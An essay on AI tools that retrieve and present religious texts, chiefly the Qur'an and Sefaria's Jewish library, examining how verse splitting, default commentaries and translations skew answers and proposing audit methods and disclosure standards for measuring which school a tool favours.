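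Even the communities that most want believers to go straight to scripture rarely want them to read one verse by itself. The Westminster Confession tells readers to interpret difficult passages by clearer ones. Salafis want Muslims to understand the Qur'an as its first generations did, and Muslims today can learn that understanding only from reports and commentaries. A tool that shows a lone verse therefore leaves out context that most of its likely defenders consider necessary.

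### A Qur'an in 6,236 pieces

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the Arabic Qur'an as 6,236 separate records, one for each verse. Each record holds the verse's text, its chapter and verse numbers and an identifier. The simpler version of the system retrieves five verses for each question. Dividing the text this way is useful because every citation points to exactly one verse, and a grader can check whether that verse supports the claim.

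Some verses need the next verse to complete their meaning. The fourth verse of chapter 107 reads in full, "So woe to those who pray". The fifth limits this to people who are careless about their prayers. Muslim teachers often use the pair to warn students against quoting out of context, and this corpus stores the misleading fourth verse as a separate record.

The more advanced version lets the model look up any verse by number, so it can fetch the next verse if that seems relevant. A builder could automate this by searching single verses and displaying each result with the two verses before it and the two after. Five results would bring in at most 25 verses, which is still a short page.

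Neighbouring verses don't explain a verse's occasion, the event that early Muslims connected with it. One of Bhatia and colleagues' sample questions asks when the time for the dawn prayer begins. The simple version confused dawn with sunrise. The advanced version answered "true dawn", citing verse 2:187, and the automatic grader marked it correct. That verse is about fasting and doesn't mention the dawn prayer. It permits eating and drinking at night until a white thread is distinct from a black one. According to al-Bukhari's collection, a Companion named Adi took this literally and kept two threads under his pillow, until the Prophet told him that the threads in the verse meant daylight and darkness.

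Jurists drew on hadith to connect the start of the fast with the start of the prayer's time, and to distinguish true dawn from an earlier glow in the sky. None of this is in the 6,236 records, so the model presumably learned it in training. The answer is right, but the citation supports only part of it. Bhatia and colleagues list "citation laundering" among the risks of their system. The term seems to fit any answer that appears more authoritative than the text it cites can justify.

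Verse numbers can also mislead a reader about which rule still applies. Suppose a widow asks how long she must wait before remarrying. Verse 2:234 sets a wait of four months and ten days, while 2:240 mentions a year's maintenance in the husband's home, the provision at issue in the Privy Council case of 1897. Most jurists hold that 2:234 came later and replaced the year in 2:240, although it appears six verses earlier. A search will probably return both verses because they are about the same subject, but the records don't show which one jurists apply.

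Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their system serves questions about hadith, jurisprudence and scholarly consensus less well because it relies mainly on the Qur'an. They present it as research, not as a source of fatwas. A public tool built on the same records would need at least a note on each verse that most jurists consider replaced, and someone would have to decide which jurists to count.

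### Four commentaries on one verse

A commentary can supply what a verse lacks, but commentaries differ about what believers should do. Verse 4:34 of the Qur'an describes men as responsible for women. If a husband fears *nushuz* (which commentators explain as disobedience, ill conduct or hostility) from his wife, the verse tells him to admonish her, then to stay away from her in bed, and then to strike her. If she obeys, he may not take further action against her. The next verse tells each family to appoint an arbiter.

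Ayesha Chaudhry, a scholar at the University of British Columbia, struggled with this verse as a Muslim girl in Toronto because it seemed to let husbands hit their wives. She told UBC News (*Open to interpretation*, 2014) that she was puzzled when she later learned that some Muslim scholars read it in ways that did not condone violence. Someone who uses a Qur'an app today may have the same experience, depending on which commentary the app opens.

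The English *Tafsir* page for the verse on Quran.com shows signed-out readers a commentary that Alim's *Surah 4. An-Nisaa' Ayah 34* attributes to Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century scholar in Damascus. According to this commentary, God has ordered wives to obey their husbands, and a husband may discipline his wife "without severe beating" if advice and separation have failed. It also quotes a hadith that angels curse a wife who refuses her husband's bed, and ends by warning that God will punish husbands who wrong their wives.

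The English text is an abridgement that leaves out two passages from Ibn Kathir's Arabic commentary. In one, a woman complained that her husband had slapped her, and the Prophet was ready to let her retaliate before this verse was revealed. In the other, the Prophet remarked that men whose wives came to him with such complaints were not the best of men. A reader who takes the English version to represent Ibn Kathir's commentary therefore gets a harsher impression than the full work gives.

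Al-Tabari, who wrote more than four centuries before Ibn Kathir, quotes an early authority who said the blow meant one with a *siwak*, a small stick for cleaning teeth. Zamzam Academy's *Wife Beating in the Qur’an and Domestic Violence* cites this passage and lists five other early commentaries that support this reading. But al-Tabari also argued that the second step, staying away from her in bed, meant tying her up at home, and later scholars condemned him for it. A search that returns only one paragraph of his commentary could make him look like either the mildest or the harshest commentator, depending on the paragraph.

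Two twentieth-century commentators reach different practical conclusions. Abul A'la Maududi, the founder of a large Islamic movement in South Asia, wrote that the Prophet reluctantly permitted husbands to strike their wives and disliked the practice, but that some wives would not change without it. The Tunisian scholar Ibn Ashur held that if the authorities cannot trust husbands to stay within the limits, they may forbid them to strike their wives and punish those who do. A husband who reads only the English Ibn Kathir learns that he may hit his wife within limits, but not that, according to Ibn Ashur, a law against it can be consistent with Islam.

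Quran.com also has a tab for answers to common questions. Its answer to *Can this verse be used to justify domestic violence?* stresses that the Prophet never hit his wives, and it limits any blow to what someone could do with a pencil or toothbrush. It adds that some jurists let a wife ask a judge to annul the marriage if her husband abuses her. That could matter more to a woman whose husband hits her than anything in the English commentary, but she would have to open another tab to find it.

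*A new approach to the Quran’s “Wife-Beating Verse” (al-Nisa 4:34)* reports the historian Karen Bauer's finding that almost every scholar who interpreted the verse restricted the permission to strike a wife. A page of classical commentaries would show these restrictions well, but it would probably omit the readings that reject striking altogether, because those are mostly modern. A reader could take their absence as evidence that no Muslim scholar holds them.

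### Rashi and his grandson

In Exodus 13:9, the story of leaving Egypt is to be a sign on the hand and a reminder between the eyes. Rashi, the eleventh-century French rabbi whose commentary Jewish children usually study first, takes this to mean that people must write out the relevant passages and bind them on the head and arm. Observant Jewish men do this on weekday mornings with tefillin, small leather boxes that contain the passages. Rashi's grandson, known as Rashbam, writes that the plain sense of the verse is that people should always remember the story, as if it were written on their hands. He compares the verse with a line of love poetry in the Song of Songs, "Set me as a seal upon your heart".

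Rashbam explains elsewhere in his commentary that the law comes from the rabbis' reading, and that he is investigating the plain sense as a separate question. Someone who saw only his note on this verse might decide that tefillin rest on a misunderstanding, as Karaites have long argued. A tool that retrieves the note without his explanation would quote him accurately and still lead the reader to a conclusion he rejected.

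In Sefaria's library, a reader who opens Rashbam from the list of commentaries beside the verse can see that Rashi is there too, but the chatbot may quote only one of them.

Ansari's developers chose a compilation instead of one author's commentary. Kadous and colleagues call it the "Encyclopedia of Evidence-based Tafsir". The name probably translates *Mawsu'at al-tafsir al-ma'thur*, a modern Arabic work that collects interpretations from the Prophet, the Companions and the two generations after them. The work also includes comments by the later scholars al-Tabari, Ibn Atiyya, Ibn Taymiyya, Ibn al-Qayyim and Ibn Kathir.

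If that is the work, "evidence" means reports from early Muslims, not a commentator's own reasoning. Many Sunnis trust this kind of commentary most. But the encyclopedia would leave out Ibn Ashur and the Shia imams. Three of its five later scholars are Ibn Taymiyya and two of his students, so their agreement counts for less than it seems. The choice currently affects few answers because Ansari searches the encyclopedia in only about 3% of conversations.

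### Translation as commentary

A translator has to settle many of the questions that commentators discuss, usually without telling the reader. Sefaria's *Preface to “The Contemporary Torah”* opens with a remark by the Bible scholar Adele Berlin that translation is "exegesis that does not have the space to explain or justify itself". Brandeis University's *Muslim Sexual Ethics* avoids the problem in verse 4:34 by leaving three words in Arabic, including *nushuz*, on the grounds that nobody can translate them without taking a position. Few readers would put up with that for a whole book. English translators have handled the verse's most disputed verb in several ways:

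| Translation | The disputed words | What marks the translator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Verse on Alim's Ibn Kathir page | beat them | Nothing |
| Brandeis University | strike them | A note that the literal meaning is in question |
| Yusuf Ali | beat them (lightly) | Parentheses around "lightly" |
| Mustafa Khattab, on Quran.com | discipline them gently | Half-brackets around "gently", and a footnote |
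| Laleh Bakhtiar | go away from them | Nothing in the verse itself |

The Arabic has no word for "lightly" or "gently". Yusuf Ali's translation, which Quran.is uses, and Khattab's both use punctuation to show careful readers that the word was added. But Khattab's half-brackets don't cover "discipline", which is as much an interpretation as "gently". On Quran.com, a reader sees "discipline them gently" in the translation and then "beat them" in the commentary below it. A chatbot that copies only the translation could also drop the brackets and the footnote, and its user would then see no sign of a dispute.

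### The gender-sensitive Bible on Sefaria

Foer was defending Sefaria's choice of books in a dispute that began in May 2023, after Sefaria added a revised translation of the Prophets from the Jewish Publication Society (JPS). The new edition, which JPS calls "gender-sensitive", uses ordinary pronouns for people but avoids them for God. The Times of Israel's *Backlash over ‘gender-sensitive’ Hebrew Bible translation that uses ‘God,’ not ‘He’* compares Isaiah 55:6 in the 1985 JPS edition, "Seek the LORD while He can be found", with the new version, "Seek GOD while you can". Critics also objected to *The Contemporary Torah*, a similar 2006 adaptation of the JPS Torah that Sefaria already carried.

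In Cross-Currents' *Sefaria and Koren*, the Orthodox rabbi Avrohom Gordimer argued that the 2006 version falsifies the Torah to serve secular values. He holds that every grammatical gender in the Torah has a purpose, and that masculine and feminine words for God refer to different ways God acts in the world. He did not claim that God is male, but he thinks a translator who removes the pronouns removes part of what the text teaches.

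Rabbi Gil Student, another Orthodox critic, thought the gender-sensitive approach was less radical than people feared, but found the results clumsy and sometimes wrong. He cites Exodus 21:7, which the 2006 version translates as "When a parent sells a daughter as a slave". The Hebrew has "a man", and under the Mishnah a father could sell his daughter but a mother could not. Nobody applies this law today, but a reader who sees only "parent" cannot tell where the rabbis found the distinction.

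The JPS side also claimed accuracy. *A New Jewish Bible Triggers a Translation Debate* (Publishers Weekly, 2023) reports that the publisher wanted the most historically accurate translation that would also resonate with contemporary readers. The 2006 preface argues that Hebrew has no neutral pronoun, so its writers would have had to use masculine forms even for a God beyond gender. In English, "He" and "Lord" suggest a male being to many readers, whatever they believe about God. The editor also objects to some neutral wording. He criticises the older JPS version for writing "children" in a passage about gifts reserved for priests, where the Hebrew meant sons.

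Some Orthodox Jews agreed with him. In The Forward's *At an online Torah library, the people of the book*, the teacher Akiva Weisinger says that describing God as a gendered being is "literal nonsense" given the history of Jewish philosophy. Gordimer could accept that and still object, because the two sides disagree mainly about whether the grammar carries a message. The preface concedes to the critics that many historians think ancient Israelites understood their God to be male, and that if they are right, masculine English would be the most accurate. The editor replies that the Torah never gives God a body with a sex and warns against picturing God as a man or a woman. That supports his choice, but it is an argument about theology as well as grammar, and a reader of Isaiah 55:6 sees the translation without the argument for it.

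Much of the anger was about the default translation. Sefaria offers at least a dozen English translations of the Bible, and Foer stressed that users can choose between them. Student replied that a reader who never changes the settings has not chosen. He compared Sefaria to a library where a librarian hands visitors a non-Orthodox Bible at the door. He wrote that the gender-sensitive versions were the default for both the Torah and the Prophets, but The Times of Israel reported that the new version was not the default for the Prophets. Sefaria may have changed the setting between the two articles. Either way, the disagreement shows how hard it can be for users to learn which translation others see.

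Sefaria has also published a translator's working notes on the new edition, *Commentary on Gender Choices in RJPS Torah*. The notes explain selected passages where the revised Torah differs from the older translation, so readers who question a word choice there can look up the reason for it. They help a tool's users only if the tool links to them when it quotes the verse.

### Translations made with AI

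In early 2026 Sefaria released its first AI-assisted translation, of the *Kli Yakar*, a Torah commentary by a rabbi who led the Jews of Prague in the early seventeenth century. Claude 3.7 wrote the English. Francis Nataf, a translation specialist at Sefaria, then led a six-month edit in which editors compared every word with the Hebrew and retranslated inaccurate passages. Sefaria marks the translation with a star-shaped symbol and uses different icons for AI-assisted and AI-generated content.

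The label is honest and the review sounds thorough, but readers can't use the symbol to find the disputed words, because it only shows how Sefaria made the translation. A purely human translation has no symbol and may contain just as many hidden choices. An icon for a whole page can also cover different amounts of checking. Staff reviewed and edited 14,000 of the 15,500 introductions to sources on Sefaria's AI-generated topic pages, but the icon doesn't show which ones.

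Chatbots also translate as they answer. Ansari's Qur'an search returns Arabic and English, but its users also write in many other languages. When someone asks in Turkish or Indonesian, the model presumably translates the verse itself, without an editor. The Qur'an has published translations in all the major languages, so the program could quote one and name the translator. A legal encyclopedia or a minor commentary may have no published translation, in which case the program should label the translation as the model's own.

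### What to put beside a passage

A builder can show no commentary. This keeps the page short and suits readers who want to reason from scripture themselves. It fails when the passage depends on something outside it, as the verses about prayer and widows do. Interpretation can also still enter the answer, because the model may explain the passage from what it learned in training, as it seems to have done with the dawn prayer, which would give the user a commentary with no author.

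If a tool uses one named commentary by default, users at least know whose reading they are getting, and scholars can check the whole work. A synagogue or mosque that follows a particular authority would reasonably want this. In a general tool, users who don't recognise the name tend to take that commentary as the view of Islam as a whole. Builders who work in English are also limited to the few commentaries that have been translated. Alim's menu, for example, lists only Ibn Kathir and Maududi.

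Sefaria has tried showing several commentaries together in a guide to Pirkei Avot, the Mishnah's collection of ethical sayings. Google's Gemini read each saying with its commentaries, identified questions on which the commentaries differed and summarised each answer. Claude then scored every summary from one to ten for relevance and accuracy. People reviewed all the content to some degree and looked again at anything that scored five or below. The guide shows newcomers that the commentaries disagree and what they disagree about. But scoring the summaries can't reveal a dispute that Gemini didn't list. Readers may also pick whichever answer they like best.

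The last option is to use the reader's own school. Student did this by moving to AlHaTorah, a site run by Orthodox Jews that reuses some of Sefaria's texts in a setting he finds more comfortable. This option respects communities in which laypeople learn a verse through particular teachers, and it spares people commentaries they would never consult. However, newcomers have no school to select, and the option can hide disagreements within a school as well as between schools. A database of users' religious affiliations could also endanger members of a persecuted minority.

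A general tool should probably let users name a school without requiring an account, and show everyone else at least two commentaries that lead to different actions. On tefillin, that would mean Rashi and Rashbam, with Rashbam's own explanation of how he treats the law. On Quran 4:34, it should include both a classical and a modern reading, each with its date and the author's school. The tool could also highlight words that its translations render differently, such as the Arabic verb in 4:34 translated as "beat", "discipline" and "go away from", so that readers know to ask why.

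## Measuring which side a tool favours

A tool can favour one side even if its builder chose every text, grade, ranking rule and commentary carefully, because the effects of these choices combine in ways that are hard to predict. To check for this, someone has to ask the finished tool about disputed questions and count how often it shows each side's material. The main published tests of AI systems on Islamic questions mostly score a model's answer, not the passages shown with it, so they are useful in an audit but can't replace one.

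### Choosing questions and wordings

An audit starts with people from each side. They list questions that divide their communities, then agree on a sentence describing each position. *Sacred or Synthetic*, by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, includes a good example, which is whether Muslims may hold the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Abu Hanifa and Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, said no, while al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal said yes. Both sides accept that the Prophet once prayed for the Negus, a king of Abyssinia who died abroad. Abu Hanifa and Malik explained this as the Prophet's special privilege, and their opponents replied that nobody had shown evidence for this.

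The auditor then writes each question in several ways. A jurist might ask, "Is the funeral prayer for an absent person prescribed?", while a mourner might type, "My uncle was buried in Canada, can we pray for him here?" Someone who has heard an objection might ask whether it is wrong to hold the prayer without the body. Search programs tend to rank passages higher when they share words with the question, so these versions may bring up different passages.

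Details about the user can matter even more. Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues (2026), in *SectEval*, gave 15 language models 88 questions, each with one Sunni and one Shia answer. When they added "I am from Iran" to the English questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer 9.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% when they added "I am from Saudi Arabia". When they asked the models to reason step by step, GPT-4o's share of Sunni answers in English rose from 48.1% to 65.2%, and all 15 models favoured the Sunni side. These are old models with no library to search, but an auditor who used only one prompt would have badly misjudged them.

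The evidence about language is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers' statistical test found no significant change between English and Hindi in DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, although the abstract says both often favoured Shia answers in English and switched to Sunni ones in Hindi. Their count of individual switches shows both models moving slightly towards Shia answers in Hindi. Three of the 15 models did change significantly, two towards Sunni answers and one towards Shia ones. But testing 15 models is likely to produce about one false alarm, and none of the three results would remain significant after the usual correction for this. An auditor should still test every language that many users write in, because a change of language also changes what the search program has to match.

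A model that adapts to the user's country is not obviously doing something wrong. Most Iranians are Twelver Shia, so a Shia answer will usually suit them. But it will not suit Iran's Sunni minority, who may not realise that naming their country changed the answer.

### Turning labels into a measure of exposure

The auditor saves the passages from each search, in order, and gives them to labellers from different schools, who mark which position each passage supports. The labellers shouldn't know how highly the tool ranked a passage or which version of the tool returned it.

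Many passages are easy to label, but the report about the Negus isn't, because both sides use it. A newcomer who sees it alone will probably conclude that the prayer is allowed. A Hanafi jurist may quote it only to explain why it sets no precedent. The labellers could mark it as shared evidence and separately record what a newcomer would conclude from it alone. They assign no position to passages that only give background, such as how to perform the prayer.

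To weight passages by their place on the page, search researchers often use 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), which gives the first five places weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Then:

exposure of a position = total weight of the passages that support it ÷ total weight of all the passages that take a position

Suppose the tool shows five passages on the absent funeral prayer. The first, second and fourth reject the prayer, and the third and fifth allow it. The rejecting side has 60% of the passages by a simple count, but its weighted share is 2.06 ÷ 2.95, or about 70%. The weights are only a guess at how people read, so the auditor should report both figures. The auditor should also label the model's explanation separately, since it can favour one side even when the list below it is balanced.

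Whether 70% counts as tilt depends on the standard the builder has chosen. If the two answers should get equal exposure, the side that rejects the prayer has 20 points too many. If exposure should match the texts, and 75% of the relevant passages in the corpus reject the prayer, that side has 5 points too few. The builder has to publish the standard before the test, or they will be tempted to pick whichever one makes the tool look best.

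An average over many disputes can hide tilts in opposite directions. In Maheshwari and colleagues' English results, the models together chose the Shia answer 62.2% of the time on history and faith, but only 42% of the time on fasting, pilgrimage and marriage. Combining the topics would give something close to an even split. An audit should therefore report the average size of the tilt regardless of direction, as well as the average with direction included. It should also report how often each position was missing from the page, since a reader who sees one dissenting passage at least knows there is a dispute.

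The number of disputes limits how precise the average can be, and five wordings of one question count as one dispute. Suppose the tilt varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 36 disputes, the average has a standard error of 30 ÷ √36, or 5 points, so an average tilt of 8 points could easily be chance. With 144 disputes, the standard error is 2.5 points, and an average tilt of 8 points would be hard to dismiss as chance.

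### Changing one part at a time

If the audit finds a tilt, the builder can look for its cause by changing one part of the tool and asking the same questions again. Here is how that might look for the dispute about whether a woman may uncover her face, with invented numbers:

| Version of the tool | Exposure of "she may uncover it" |
|---|---|
| As released | 25% |
| More books in the corpus | 27% |
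| Grade filter turned off | 40% |
| Different ranker | 30% |
| Commentaries removed | 26% |
| More books and no grade filter | 50% |

The grade filter is the largest single cause. The extra books add only 2 points when the filter is on, because it removes many of their passages. With the filter off, the same books add 10 points. So the builder should test likely pairs of changes before deciding that a part doesn't matter.

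Bhatia and colleagues used this method to study accuracy, not tilt. The language model Fanar-2-27B answered 48.65% of questions correctly without retrieval, 51.50% with a single search and 57.30% when it could search repeatedly. They did not retrain the model, so the gains probably come from the searching. Elsewhere, the paper gives 48.05% for the same model without retrieval, and the two figures for its Arabic answers differ by 2.2 points. A builder should run the unchanged tool more than once to see how much its results vary between runs.

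Their results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, are easier to misread. Its score rose 27 points, from 21.85% to 48.90%, and in the paper's introduction they attribute this gain to retrieval. But they had also given the model extra training, which had already raised its score to 30.83%. Retrieval and repeated searching account for the other 18 points.

### A test of school preference

The best-known attempt to measure whether a model favours one school of Islamic law is part of *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadith and fiqh. In 800 of them, the question names no school, and each of the four options is the correct ruling of a different Sunni school. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

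The researchers use a chi-squared test to check whether a model's choices are too uneven to be chance. Suppose, with invented counts, that a model chooses the Hanafi answer 280 times, the Maliki 200, the Shafi'i 180 and the Hanbali 140. For each school, one takes the difference from 200, squares it and divides by 200:

chi-squared = 80²/200 + 0²/200 + 20²/200 + 60²/200 = 32 + 0 + 2 + 18 = 52

With four options, a model with no preference would score above 7.81 only 5% of the time, so a score of 52 is very strong evidence of a preference.

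The score grows with the number of questions as well as the size of the preference. If the model chose in the same proportions on only 80 questions (28, 20, 18 and 14), chi-squared would be 5.2, below the threshold. A more intuitive measure of the preference's size is how many answers would have to change to make the four schools equal. Here that is 80 out of 800, or 10%.

Abdelaal and colleagues ran the test on 26 models. They found no lean that all the models shared:

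| System | Result on the 800 questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Almost even, with a chi-squared of 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hanbali answer chosen 35.6% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Uneven, with a chi-squared of 16.06 |
| Models specialised in Arabic | Hanafi answer chosen 32–33% of the time |
| Ansari (tested later) | Leans Shafi'i |

These figures don't fit together. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer on 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared must be at least 48, no matter how its other answers were divided. Even a share of 32% gives at least 21. Yet Abdelaal and colleagues write that only Claude Opus 4.5's result remained significant once they raised the threshold to allow for testing 26 models. Its chi-squared of 16.06 on 800 answers would also mean that it chose no school more than about 31% of the time, a weaker preference than GPT-5.1's. Perhaps some of the calculations used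 fewer than 800 answers, or one of the figures is wrong. It is safer to conclude that the models differ from one another than that only one has a preference.

The paper's explanation for the Arabic models is also doubtful. It suggests that their training data came from the Gulf and that Hanafi law predominates there. But the Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali. Models that scored higher on knowledge of Islam tended to choose more evenly, but the correlation was moderate (−0.38). GPT-5.1 got 88.4% of the knowledge questions right and still seems to have had one of the clearer preferences.

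Ansari's developers, Kadous and colleagues, report that it ranked first on the test's public leaderboard in May 2026, with an average accuracy of 94.2%, and that its school-preference result leans Shafi'i. They give no percentages for the lean, so it could be slight. It might come from Ansari's texts or instructions, or from its newer model, since Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly but Ansari now runs on a later model from the same family. Running that later model on the same questions without Ansari's search tools would help separate these explanations.

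### What a forced choice can't show

Each model in the test must reply with a single letter, which makes scoring easy. But for a tool that surfaces texts, this format mostly measures the language model that writes the answer, not the list of passages the reader sees.

Suppose a tool finds two good passages from each school, but its model then picks the Shafi'i option because the wording resembles the text most common in its training data. The test records a Shafi'i lean, although a reader would see a balanced set of passages. Now suppose another tool finds only five Hanbali passages, but its model learned about the other schools in training and spreads its choices evenly. That tool passes the test even though its readers see only Hanbali texts.

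A single-letter answer can also exaggerate a model's preference. Abdelaal and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time. A model that assigned the Hanbali option a slightly higher probability than any other on every question would choose it 800 times out of 800. If the same model wrote a paragraph, it might well describe all four schools and give the Hanbalis only a little more space.

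A model that chooses each school equally often may still favour one answer. One sample question is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid under the Hanafi option and invalid or void under the other three, so on questions like this the model would reject the marriage three times out of four.

The 800 questions could still be useful for auditing a surfacing tool. The auditor would remove the four options, enter each question and label the passages the tool returned. A small study by ZMO, a research centre in Berlin, did something partly similar. It put three questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the French chatbot Le Chat, asked for sources, and scored the choice of sources separately from implicit bias. Scoring the sources separately is the right idea, but nine answers are far too few to detect a lean, and at least one of the prompts allowed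 no more than two sources, too few to cover four schools.

### Tests that remove the disagreement

A high score on the usual tests is little evidence of whether a tool favours one side, because test writers often remove disputed questions. Bhatia and colleagues included only questions with a single accepted answer in IslamicFaithQA, their test of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. They acknowledge that many Islamic questions have several valid answers and leave those for future work. Keeping only single-answer questions is sensible if the aim is to catch invented answers, since a grader needs a definite answer to compare them with.

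Abdelaal and colleagues did something similar with hadith. About 1,000 of their questions are about how reliable a report is. To avoid ambiguity, they dropped reports that appear in nearly the same words in different collections but with different grades. These are among the reports for which the choice of grader matters most. For the "fabricated" category they used material such as Arabic poetry, and one sample question is about a proverb. A model can correctly label a proverb as not a hadith and still be unable to identify a forged report that has circulated for centuries as the Prophet's words.

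FiqhQA, the test by Atif and colleagues, preserves the disagreement between schools by naming a school in each question. It has 120 questions, each answered for all four Sunni schools in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of the Hanafi answers, 49% of the Hanbali, 41% of the Shafi'i and 37% of the Maliki. Its Arabic scores were much closer together, between 26% and 30%, but only because it did badly on every school. An audit that reported only the gaps between schools would make GPT-4o look better in Arabic than in English.

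Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because there is more Hanafi material online. Their test could also have contributed. They write that they know the Hanafi school best, and that they corrected mistakes they noticed in several entries. If the Hanafi reference answers contain fewer errors, a model that is equally accurate on all four schools will score highest on Hanafi law.

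They also told the models to answer "I don't know" if they had any doubt, using 12 questions per school in each language. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the time in Arabic and 20% in English, while GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% of its answers wrong. Refusals like these can make a tool favour one school. If it declines most Maliki questions and answers most Hanafi ones, its users will learn mainly Hanafi law, so an audit should count refusals for each school.

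IslamicLegalBench, which Ezieddin Elmahjub and colleagues published in 2026, has 718 items, covers seven schools instead of four, and tests legal reasoning as well as facts. According to Kadous and colleagues, Ansari was fully correct on 64.5% of items, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5 and 65.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ansari challenged false assumptions in questions 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. But its hallucination rate was 21.4%, whereas raters in the small Ramadan test had found no fabrications. The two tests may define hallucination differently, and harder questions give a model more chances to go wrong. These overall scores don't show whether a tool's mistakes mostly concern one school.

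A test of what answers omit would come closer to an audit. Kadous and colleagues cite one by David Wingate and colleagues, the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark (2026), which tests for "omissive bias" in answers to everyday ethical questions. It compares religions with one another. A test for a surfacing tool would have to make the same comparison within a religion, since an answer can mention Islam, Judaism and Christianity and still leave out every Islamic school but one.

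### Who decides what the positions are

Whoever lists the positions has some of the same power as whoever chooses the texts. Abdelaal and colleagues took all their fiqh questions from one encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools, by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. They acknowledge that this excludes Shia law and limits their coverage of minority opinions within each school, regional differences and new legal reasoning. Language models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions. A professor at al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed a sample of 213 and approved 207, which is good evidence that the questions match the book but doesn't show that followers of each school would describe their position the same way.

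A test can also have the same gaps as the tool. Atif and colleagues took FiqhQA's rulings from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia of fiqh, which is probably the same encyclopedia that Ansari searches. If the encyclopedia leaves out an opinion, Ansari can't find it there and FiqhQA can't detect the omission. An auditor should therefore list positions from sources the tool doesn't use, and ask scholars from each community what is missing.

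Labellers will disagree too. When two people checked the English answers for Atif and colleagues, they had an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the Arabic answers the score was 0.69, barely enough for tentative conclusions. Those labellers had a reference answer to compare with, and deciding which side an old passage supports is usually harder. Majority vote alone shouldn't settle disputed labels, since two Hanafis and a Shafi'i may decide every close case in the Hanafis' favour. The auditor can calculate exposure once with each side's labels. If the tool leans the same way both times, the labellers' loyalties don't explain the result.

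Using a language model as the labeller would be much cheaper, but its labels would need checking. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, a model that graded answers agreed with human graders on 79% of a sample of 200. An audit could tolerate mistakes that fell evenly on both sides, but a model's mistakes may be uneven because, like a keyword search, it could miss permissions that jurists word as "no harm in it".

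Some positions are too small for an exposure figure to mean much. If exposure should be proportional to the number of texts, a view with three texts among hundreds should hardly ever appear in a list of ten, so its absence from a few pages doesn't show that the tool is biased against it. Maheshwari and colleagues avoided this problem by including only mainstream Sunni and Shia positions, but their test therefore can't measure how a model treats any others. For a small position, the auditor can check whether the tool finds it when someone asks for it by name, and whether the tool ever mentions it to someone who doesn't know the name.

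New positions are harder to list because the experts may not have heard of them when they write the list. A question about joining a funeral prayer by video call may have only a few recent fatwas, and their disagreements may not match those between the old schools. The labellers need an "other" category and a rule for adding a position to the list, such as requiring two independent texts that argue for it. If a tenth of the passages are labelled "other", the list needs revising before anyone relies on the exposure figures.

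## Telling users how the sources were chosen

An audit may find that a tool gives one side 70% of the page, but this helps users only if somebody tells them. A Shafi'i who knows that a list comes mostly from Hanafi books can treat it as one school's case and look up the other side. To discount a tilt in this way, an adherent would need to know:

- which texts the tool can search, by title and edition, and which ones the builder knowingly left out
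- whose grades it uses to label, rank or filter texts
- how it orders passages, and how many it gives the model
- which commentary and translation it shows by default
- what instructions the builder has given the model
- when any of these changed, and how

The omissions are probably the most useful disclosure, because users can look up what a library contains but rarely notice what is missing. The dated record matters because all the other disclosures go out of date.

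### What four tools disclose

Sefaria and Ansari can be compared with two other tools. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English system from Qatar that people used about 1.9 million times in less than a year. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, answers questions about Catholicism. It is named after the Church's teaching authority, which the pope and bishops exercise.

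The table covers what the builders have published about their own tools. "None found" means no public statement turned up. That result is least certain for Magisterium AI, where the evidence is Longbeard's homepage and press coverage.

| | Sefaria | Ansari | Fanar-Sadiq | Magisterium AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts included | Whole library open to browse | Two encyclopedias named, hadith collections not listed | Types of text, few titles | Totals and a few titles |
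| Texts left out | Selection policy, no list | None found | None found | None found |
| Hadith grades | Not applicable | Grade given to the model, grader unnamed | "Authenticated" hadith, grader unnamed | Not applicable |
| Order of results | Search methods named, scoring not explained | Search limits published, outside services do the scoring | Similarity search, 12 documents by default | None found |
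| Default commentary and translation | None found for the assistant | Commentary named, translation unnamed | None found | None found |
| Instructions to the model | Main rules summarised | Published | Some prompts in full, legal prompt summarised | None found |
| Dated record of changes | None found for prompts | Public code repository | None found | None found |

No tool covers the whole list, and none seems to publish a list of the texts it left out. Abbas and colleagues describe Fanar-Sadiq's method in detail but are vague about which books it uses. They give the collection for legal questions as over 50,000 documents and the general collection as over 500,000, and say both include hadith, legal texts and fatwas. The smaller collection may be part of the larger one. The legal search also has "source diversity enforcement", but they don't define diversity, so a user can't tell whether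 it means different schools or just different websites.

Users learn little about Magisterium AI's sources from the number of documents it searches. *Catholic chat bot*, an article on the US bishops' conference (USCCB) website, reported in 2024 that the tool drew on more than 5,700 magisterial documents and 2,300 other works. Longbeard has since given figures of 25,115 magisterial documents and 4,344 other works. A Catholic who asked the same question at both times was searching very different collections, but couldn't tell from the totals what Longbeard had added.

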